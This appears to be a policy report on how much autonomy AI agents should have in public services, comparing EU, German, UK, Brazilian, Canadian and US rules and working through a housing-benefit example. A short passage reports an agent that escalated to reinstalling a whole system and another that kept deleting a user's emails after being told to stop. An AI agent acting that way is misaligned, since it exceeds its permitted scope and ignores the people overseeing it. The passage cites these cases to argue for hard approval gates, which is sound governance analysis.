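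Publishing information about an AI system doesn't necessarily let the public see how people oversee it. In November 2025, Canada released a public register of AI systems used by the federal government. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and classified 86% of the systems as internal tools for efficiency. The register described what the technology did but gave little information about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that its use required. They warn that it may offer "visibility without contestability". Because they studied the register and not the systems, their results show only that the public could learn little about these safeguards from the entries, not that the departments lacked them.

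#### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how US federal agencies manage AI. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, housing or access to important government services.

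Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by the system's decisions should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

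An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after determining in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track the waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget. The officer works for the agency that wants the exception, whereas in Germany the agency would need a law to make one. Certain small pilots are also exempt.

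The memorandum directs federal agencies and doesn't create rights that a tenant can enforce in court. It also doesn't bind a city that runs its own housing benefit, although the due process rules in *Goldberg* and later cases would still apply.

### How the defaults compare

| Law | Default | Who must justify a departure | Human role | Right to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated significant decisions prohibited | The organisation, by showing that an exception applies | Intervention on request, if the exception is contract or consent | Yes for contract or consent; otherwise set by the authorising law |
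| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Fully automated decisions prohibited | Legislators, by authorising automation | An official decides wherever there is discretion or a margin of judgment | Objection or court action under ordinary administrative law |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Permitted with safeguards; mostly prohibited if based on sensitive data | The organisation, if it uses sensitive data | Intervention on request | Representations, human intervention and contest |
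| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20 | Permitted | Nobody in advance, beyond ordinary data protection duties | None required | Review on request, possibly by software |
| EU: AI Act | High-risk systems permitted if they meet set duties (from December 2027) | Developers and users who claim that a system isn't high-risk | Trained overseers who can override or stop the system | Explanation, but no right to a new decision |
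| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Depends on impact level | The department, through its impact assessment | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Explanation and existing routes of appeal |
| US: M-25-21 | High-impact AI permitted if it meets minimum practices | The agency's chief AI officer, through a written waiver | Oversight suited to the use | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |

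These laws can differ less in effect than in name. The GDPR prohibits automated decisions, but a legislature can authorise thousands of them in one sentence. The UK permits them, but an agency that handles health data may need much the same legal basis as before. The table also leaves out enforcement, and a modest right that an agency honours within a week may help a tenant more than a strong one that takes two years to enforce in court.

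### Objections to the rules and the delay

Businesses and digital-rights groups both dislike the EU's efforts to simplify its laws, for opposite reasons. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which complained that the reforms were too slow, costly and complicated. Rights groups said the reforms went too far.

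The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. A delay doesn't solve that problem, because developers will face the same duties when it ends. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only gained time.

Her criticism is somewhat persuasive, because a company that considers a requirement unworkable gains little from meeting it 16 months later. But if the main difficulty is that the technical standards are unfinished, developers do need more time. Without standards, a city could spend a lot of money documenting its agent and still not know whether the documents were adequate.

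Until December 2027, a tenant cannot use Article 86 to find out what part an AI agent played in a cut that a caseworker signed. Article 22 of the GDPR already protects her if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and *SCHUFA* may help if the caseworker relied heavily on the agent. The delay therefore leaves the largest gap in protection when the caseworker did some real checking but the tenant still can't tell how the agent influenced the result.

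Supporters of simpler data laws are also unhappy with the governments' version of the reform. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complains that the Council is cutting the binding text while lengthening the explanatory preamble, which gives more power over interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings, in his view, made reform necessary. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) makes a similar complaint in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, arguing that the reform has taken a step in completely the wrong direction. EDRi welcomed the Council's retreat from simplification but warns in *The Digital Omnibus* that dangerous risks remain.

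Lobel and Huq would also object, independently of the reforms, that a prohibition such as Article 22 applies even when the machine makes better decisions. A legislature can authorise a system that performs well, but tenants live with worse decisions until it does. The prohibition is easier to defend as a temporary default than as a judgment that people decide better.

Green's criticism of human oversight applies to parts of the AI Act. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't reliably prevent it. The duties to monitor the system and keep logs are more promising because they can reveal errors that reviewers miss. They would be stronger if the public body also had to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

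### One stopped payment under three laws

Suppose the agent again mistakes the back pay for a raise and stops the tenant's benefit overnight, without anyone looking at the file.

In Germany, the office would have to show that the law allowed it to automate this decision. Section 31a permits automation only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and one payslip far above the others is arguably such a reason. If she mentioned the back pay on her form, the office also had to consider it. She could challenge the decision on either ground, usually within a month, and use the GDPR to ask how the agent had used her income data. An objection often suspends a German administrative decision until the authority has dealt with it, with exceptions that include some welfare payments. Whether her rent gets paid in the meantime may therefore depend on procedural rules unrelated to AI.

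In the UK, the office could generally let the agent stop the payment, unless the decision relied on sensitive data. It would have to tell the tenant about the decision and let her give her side, reach a human and contest the result. Benefit law also lets her ask the council to reconsider and appeal to an independent tribunal, normally within a month. A good caseworker could correct the mistake in one phone call, but the data protection rules don't require the office to call her before it stops the payment, or to keep paying her while it reconsiders.

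Canada's directive doesn't bind cities, so suppose a federal department runs the benefit there. The result would depend on the system's impact assessment score. A system with more than 50% of the possible impact points is at least Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it can deduct 15% from the impact score. An agent that scored 55% would drop to about 47% (0.55 × 0.85), which is Level II.

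The deduction rewards departments for consulting experts, testing their data and planning for errors, all of which could make the agent safer. But by lowering the score from 55% to 47%, it also removes the requirement that an official, who might have asked about the payslip, decide whether to stop the tenant's payment. The agent could then stop it alone, even though losing her home would be no easier for her to reverse.

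## How should the level be chosen for a particular task?

Canada's directive gives a whole system one impact level, but an agent may do several jobs, and mistakes in some are far more dangerous than in others. A city with a default level of autonomy would do better to list the actions its benefits agent can take and choose a level of autonomy for each one.

### One action at a time

Under an accountable default, the agent starts with permission to gather and prepare information, and a caseworker makes any change to what a tenant receives. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* calls its version of this default "minimum necessary privilege", which means that an agent gets only the access its task requires, within a clearly limited scope. For example, an agent that collects payslips can read the payroll records but can't write to the payments system.

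To rebut the presumption, the city writes down the one change it wants, such as letting the agent renew a payment alone when all the records agree. It gives its evidence, names the official who will answer for the results and explains how a tenant can get a mistake reversed. Evidence about renewals doesn't justify letting the agent stop payments. The burden of proof should also grow with the stakes. A paragraph might be enough for correcting postcodes, but letting the agent stop payments alone would need a trial with published results.

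Tenants too should be able to ask for the agent to have more or less autonomy. Those whose renewals are stuck in a queue have a good reason to want more. Each permission should expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, so that nobody has to prove harm to have it reviewed.

Setting the level for each action separately is risky because steps that look reasonable on their own can together cause harm. Suppose the agent may correct addresses without approval and gets one wrong. The letter asking for a payslip goes to the wrong flat, nobody replies, and the agent proposes stopping the payment because the tenant didn't cooperate. United Nations University describes a similar sequence in which an agent is looking for an old email. Its script fails, so it rewrites the code, installs missing software, causes a conflict and finally decides to reinstall the whole system.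 The city therefore has to classify each action by what it can lead to, and place its strongest safeguard just before the harm.

That barrier should be part of the software around the agent. United Nations University prefers blocks and approval gates to a prompt telling the model to get permission, because a model can stop following an instruction over a long chain of actions. It cites a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent managing her inbox began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop.

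### The factors

The size of a possible harm and its reversibility are separate matters. A large underpayment does little lasting damage to someone with savings if the city repays it within days, whereas a small one may get a poorer tenant evicted. Reversibility also depends partly on the city, because most wrongful cuts are easy to undo if it keeps paying while the tenant disputes them.

The agent's error rate means little until the city compares it with that of its caseworkers on the same kind of file, group by group. Published tests of AI agents are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, with checks by experts, to examine 1,304 papers on such tests. The criteria were that tasks be realistic, specific to public administration and linked into a whole process, and that results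 include cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all the criteria. An agent's high score on office tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often it will misread a payslip.

Waiting for a signature mainly hurts the city when the action is a cut and the tenant when it is a renewal.

The city also has to ask what people would get without the system. In Michigan, most people with old convictions would have got nothing, so even software that missed many of them was an improvement. Elsewhere, people may be able to see a competent caseworker within days. Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. If renewals are slow because the form is confusing, the city should compare the agent with a better form.

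A right to challenge decisions should be judged by the share of wronged tenants who find out, object and win before the damage is done. That share is usually much smaller than the share of appeals that succeed.

The last factor is how much the office can monitor. Suppose its auditors can re-examine 100 renewals a month, and the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2%. The auditors would expect to find two errors a month instead of one, and would have a 13% chance of finding none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An office that can check so few renewals would probably miss the change for months, so it should limit the agent to actions where a few months of extra errors are tolerable.

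These factors overlap with Lobel's six axes for comparing people and machines, but they give more weight to what happens after a mistake.

### A rule for reviewing first

A simple calculation can combine several of these factors. It is only illustrative, and all the numbers are invented. Let *e*₀ be the error rate without review and *e*₁ the error rate with it. Let *H* be the harm of one error in euros and *u* the share of that harm that a later challenge can't undo. *D* is the cost of delaying a case and *R* the cost of reviewing it. A person should check the case before it takes effect only if

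(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *H* × *u* > *D* + *R*.

The left side is the lasting harm that review prevents in an average case. Suppose review lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.95%, as the more careful reviewer did in the earlier break-even calculation, and delay and review together cost €20 a case.

| Harm of one error | Share that can't be undone | Lasting harm prevented per case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
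| €2,000 | 50% | 0.0105 × €2,000 × 0.5 = €10.50 | Automate |
| €20,000 | 90% | 0.0105 × €20,000 × 0.9 = €189 | Review |

With these error rates and costs, review is worthwhile once the lasting harm of an error exceeds about €1,900 (€20 ÷ 0.0105).

The first result assumes that everyone who is wronged makes a successful challenge. If only 16 in 100 do, challenges undo half the harm for those 16 and none for the rest, or 8% on average, so *u* rises from 50% to 92%. Review then prevents €19.32 of harm, almost as much as it costs. An agency with a weak appeals process therefore has much less room to automate, even if its software is just as accurate.

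High stakes don't justify review if the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. The less careful reviewer in the break-even example raised the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. In the €20,000 case, her checks would add an average of €153 of lasting harm per file, not counting her salary.

The same reviewer could still be worth having for proposed cuts, where her mistakes do much less harm than the mistakes she catches. The city should therefore estimate the two kinds of error separately whenever it can.

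Caseworker review is also only one way to reduce errors. The agent could text each tenant about any unusual figure, since the tenant often knows a fact that both the agent and the caseworker lack. If this halved the agent's 5% error rate, it would prevent €25 of lasting harm per case, even in the first row, and cost perhaps €1.

### When rights override the calculation

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can approve an arrangement that ruins a few people to save a little on everyone else. Suppose unattended stoppages save €10 on each of 100,000 cases, a total of €1 million, and cause five wrongful evictions. If the city values the harm of an eviction at €100,000, the stoppages still produce a net gain of €500,000. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that individual rights act as "trumps" that override this kind of reasoning. If a tenant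 has a right to be heard before she loses the money she lives on, the city can't deny her a hearing on the grounds that hearings are poor value.

Some legal rights do depend on a similar calculation, as due process does under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Other rights leave less room for weighing. The city can't excuse an agent's discrimination by showing that the agent's total error rate fell. It also shouldn't, as Huq argued, punish a tenant for fraud on the grounds that people like her often commit it.

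Rights don't always require a caseworker to approve a decision before it takes effect. Continuing the payment during a dispute may protect the right to be heard better than a hurried signature beforehand. If the law entitles tenants to a decision within two weeks, even careful review violates that right if the queue is two months long. Where the law requires or forbids a particular level of autonomy, as several of the laws compared earlier do, the city can use the calculation only within those limits.

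### Levels for the benefit office

The table lists a proposed level for each of the agent's actions, using the OECD's four positions for the caseworker. The levels are for an office that has tested the agent on renewals and found it at least as accurate as its staff.

| Action | Caseworker's position | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch payslips and records | Out of the loop | Read-only access, and a log of every search |
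| Correct an address | Out of the loop | Messages to the old and new addresses, and easy reversal |
| Ask about an unusual figure | Out of the loop | The message gives a phone number that a person answers |
| Renew or raise a payment when the records agree | Out of the loop | Monthly audit of a random sample |
| Renew when the records conflict | Out of the loop for a temporary renewal | A caseworker examines the file within two weeks |
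| Make a small cut under a published formula | On the loop | 30 days' notice, and any objection from the tenant blocks the cut |
| Make a larger cut | In the loop | The tenant has had a chance to explain |
| Stop a payment | Human support | A caseworker speaks to the tenant, and payment continues during a dispute |
| Report suspected fraud | Human support | The agent lists figures that don't match but gives no score |

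The small cut is the most debatable entry. It gives the tenant a veto, whereas on the usual scales of autonomy only the system's user has one. She is more likely than a caseworker with 400 files to notice that the cut is wrong. But a tenant in hospital won't object, so the city should use this arrangement only when she could go a month without the money and still keep her home, and it should accept late objections.

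For stoppages and fraud, the agent supplies facts and the caseworker forms the conclusion. If the agent wrote "likely fraud" on the file and asked for approval, the caseworker would start from the accusation. If it instead listed a $3,000 difference between a payslip and a tax record, she would have to find out why they differ. This approach won't remove automation bias, since she may still miss whatever the agent leaves off the list.

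In practice, public bodies have arranged the division of work in several ways. Four designs are especially useful for comparison.

### Automatic approval and human refusal

In the first design, the system can approve requests by itself, but a person must make any decision to deny one. California has required something close to this in health insurance since January 2025. Under Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers may approve requests automatically under the Act, but they don't have to.

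This suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does much more damage than a wrongful approval. It also reduces reviewers' workload, because they see only the cases the software couldn't approve.

But requiring a person to make any refusal doesn't ensure that the person reads the file. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022. A computer had flagged the claims as not matching the insurer's criteria, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. Even so, the process would have formally met a legal requirement that a doctor make the decision.

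Reviewers may also learn to treat every referred case as suspect. Suppose the benefit agent renews 800 of 1,000 payments and refers the other 200, of which 150 belong to tenants who qualify. A caseworker who assumes that referred tenants probably don't qualify will refuse too many. Tenants with irregular earnings would probably make up most of the 200, so they would wait longest even if the final decisions were correct. The city can limit the harm from this delay by continuing the old payment until a caseworker decides.

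Automatic approval also attracts people who have worked out what gets approved. Randomly checking approvals would help catch them, and is particularly important if the fund is limited, because each wrongful payment then leaves less for someone else.

### More attention for riskier cases

The second design keeps a person in every case but varies how much human attention each case gets. The best evidence for it comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is usual in Sweden.

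If a tenth of mammograms get a second reading, 100 mammograms take 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. The trial's earlier results showed a 44% reduction. In the full results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms.

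Those percentages are based on all cancers found either at screening or before the next screening was due. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, and another 82 and 93, respectively, appeared in the interval before the next screening. The improvement comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed the woman. The rate of interval cancers fell by 12%, which is better evidence that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers, but that fall could be due to chance. Even on a cautious reading, the radiologists using AI did at least as well with little more than half the work.

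A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial isn't evidence for letting AI clear the low-risk ones alone. It also tested the marked images and the reduced reading only together. The equivalent for the benefit office would be to have one caseworker review ordinary cuts and two independently review the riskiest. The office would first have to show that its agent's risk score identifies the files most likely to be wrong, since Yorke's experiment showed how arbitrary an untested score can be.

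The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) sets a more uniform standard. Before staff release any AI output or base a decision on it, someone responsible must check that it is accurate and suitable and be prepared to vouch for it. This is sensible for a letter or a report. But if the benefit office applied it to 500 renewals a day, the caseworker would have the same few minutes for a fraud allegation as for an unchanged payment, unless the office also set priorities.

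### Autonomy in stages

Utah has tried the third design, in which a system gains autonomy as evidence accumulates. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah suspended some of its ordinary rules for the pilot through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

The system can only renew existing prescriptions, and only for about 190 common drugs, which don't include controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can renew that class without a doctor's approval. It refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

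These conditions closely follow several of the factors. Delay can harm patients, who may run out of blood pressure tablets if they can't get an appointment. The conditions also exclude the most dangerous drugs. Setting a separate threshold for each class prevents a good record with one kind of drug from justifying autonomy with another.

However, 250 cases can reveal only fairly common mistakes. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (a statistical rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of cases). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 renewals without an error. So 250 cases are too few for a drug where one bad renewal in 100 could put someone in hospital.

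The early results that Doctronic gave the state came from urgent care, not prescription renewals. The company says its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases. That leaves about four disagreements, and the figure doesn't show who was right in them. Renewing a drug for years raises other questions, such as whether the patient has since developed kidney disease or started a medicine that interacts with the drug. The decision to raise the level should depend on how many renewals doctors changed in each drug class, how serious the changes were, and what happened to the patients.

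A staged scheme also needs rules for reducing the agent's autonomy. If the benefit office lets its agent handle renewals after 3,000 satisfactory ones, it should state beforehand what would end that permission, such as two serious errors in a month or a new version of the model. Otherwise, officials who have reassigned the caseworkers will be reluctant to admit that the agent has got worse.

### Justification and public approval

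Green proposes institutional oversight, which concerns whether an agency should use a system at all. When the stakes are above some threshold, the agency would first write a justification, and then the public or an elected body would review it and decide whether to approve.

The justification begins with "red lines", meaning uses that no improvement in accuracy could make acceptable. Green's example is facial recognition by police. If a use is permissible, the agency assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would consider an algorithm trustworthy only if it had passed rigorous tests on the task and its code, training data and development were transparent.

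Green would let an algorithm do most or all of the work when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. When the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In the two mixed cases, he would also have people decide alone until research shows that the algorithm helps them. Renewing a payment when every record agrees belongs in the first group. Deciding how to treat a tenant's lump sum of back pay needs more discretion, at least if the rules don't mention back pay.

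Supporters of the performance rule could object that the default in the mixed cases favours human judgment without testing it. They would be partly right, since an agency could keep using poor human judgment for years while it waits for research. But Green would also presume that human review doesn't work until the agency shows otherwise, so the city couldn't win approval merely by promising that a caseworker will check each cut.

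He wants agencies to show that review works by testing it before launch, first with members of the public in simulated tasks and then with the staff who will do the job. After launch, agencies would track how staff respond to the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

This would be hard for a small office. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 3.95% by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 6,100 files with review and 6,100 without. An expert would also have to establish the right answer for each file. Checking the same files before and after review would require fewer files, as would planting known errors. Several cities could also share a trial, although reviewers may perform differently in a busy office than in a quiet one.

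For the second stage, Green suggests adapting existing procedures. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance, which the council discusses at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead use notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version takes account of them, which courts often check.

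Few American states seem ready for this. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) finds that a few have set up ways to decide on certain AI systems. It argues that too many leaders plan how to introduce a system before deciding whether it is appropriate at all.

Public approval also has weaknesses that more staff wouldn't fix. Councillors may not understand the evidence, and most voters don't receive housing benefit, so a majority might accept errors that fall on a minority. Voting on every small change would also delay useful systems. The council could instead approve a table like the one above, let officials lower a level whenever they see a problem, and require a new vote to raise one. Tenants would still need a right to challenge individual decisions, because the agent could misread their payslips even at a level the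 council had approved.

### Current guidance

Recent guidance on agents differs most in who has to be convinced. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, for which a developer would have to convince an outside body, such as a government institute, a charity or a company. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent will stay at or below a stated level. The certifier would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that agent in that setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

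They suggest testing the agent by letting it attempt tasks alone, then adding help in steps, from approvals up to full collaboration, until it reaches a pass mark. This finds the least help the agent needs to succeed, but not how much it should have when a tenant's home is at stake, so a certificate could inform the city's choice but not replace it. A certificate would be most useful for ruling out an agent that acts without approval when its supplier promised it wouldn't.

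The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a similar document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, for organisations that use agents. The profile covers an agent from design and assessment through deployment to monitoring. The guidance also covers who has the authority to make which decisions.

The reporting standard from Nemkova and colleagues is for researchers, who would have to convince readers and reviewers. Under it, a paper should justify the system's autonomy, name the community affected, match its evidence to its claims, describe the community's part in defining the problem and overseeing the system, and report limitations and failures. They also want researchers to publish decisions not to deploy a system. A city could use the same headings for its own justification. Learning that another city had tried an agent for stoppages and abandoned it would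 be more useful than seeing another successful simulation.

The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), written for the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, advises state and local agencies that build agents for non-experts, such as a chatbot that helps people apply for benefits. Its four principles are to define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. It treats these as goals that small teams may not fully meet, and recommends that such teams prioritise the elements most relevant to their agent's risks, record what they can't do and why, and plan to close the gaps.

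That advice is realistic for a chatbot that explains a form, but some gaps should prevent the launch of an agent that stops payments. For example, if the office can't restore a payment quickly, noting that gap wouldn't help a tenant who needs the money.

Officials from several countries formed the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government and introduced it in the post *Governing with agentic AI* (2026). They expect agents to bring real value to public services but think the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. They don't expect agents to develop identically in countries with different laws and administrative traditions, which is a good reason to be cautious about copying another government's levels of autonomy. The post gives the members' own views and isn't official OECD policy.

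### Diia.AI and TAMM

Two governments already offer agents to the public. Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out government services through a chat, according to *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026). It launched in September 2025, and its first service was issuing income certificates. A user asks for a certificate in ordinary language, and the agent requests it from the state's records and delivers it without an official handling the request.

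TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, is building similar access to tasks that involve several agencies. In October 2025, the emirate announced AutoGov, a feature for recurring chores such as renewing licences and paying bills. Once a user has set it up, AutoGov can start these tasks by itself.

Parazzoli and Monge divide autonomy into who starts a task and how far the agent goes before it checks with a person. With the income certificate, the user starts the task and the agent has little to decide. AutoGov can start a task on its own, but within a standing instruction from the person affected. In both examples the agent does something the user asked for. A wrong certificate is easy to replace, and an unwanted licence renewal usually costs a fee. These are sensible actions to automate early, but they have little bearing on whether an agent should be able to take a benefit away.

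Most governments haven't got this far. Parazzoli and Monge cite a World Bank-led comparison of 166 countries, which found that in every country, AI systems were better at describing public services than at using them.

People are also using their own agents to deal with governments, and no government office can set those agents' level of autonomy. Parazzoli and Monge point out that the government can't choose the model, see its instructions or tell whether the citizen intended what the agent submitted. They suggest that governments might admit only certified agents and have citizens confirm their identity. The benefit office could also add its own check where a mistake would do serious harm. If a tenant's agent tried to withdraw her claim, for example, the office could keep paying her until she confirmed the withdrawal herself.
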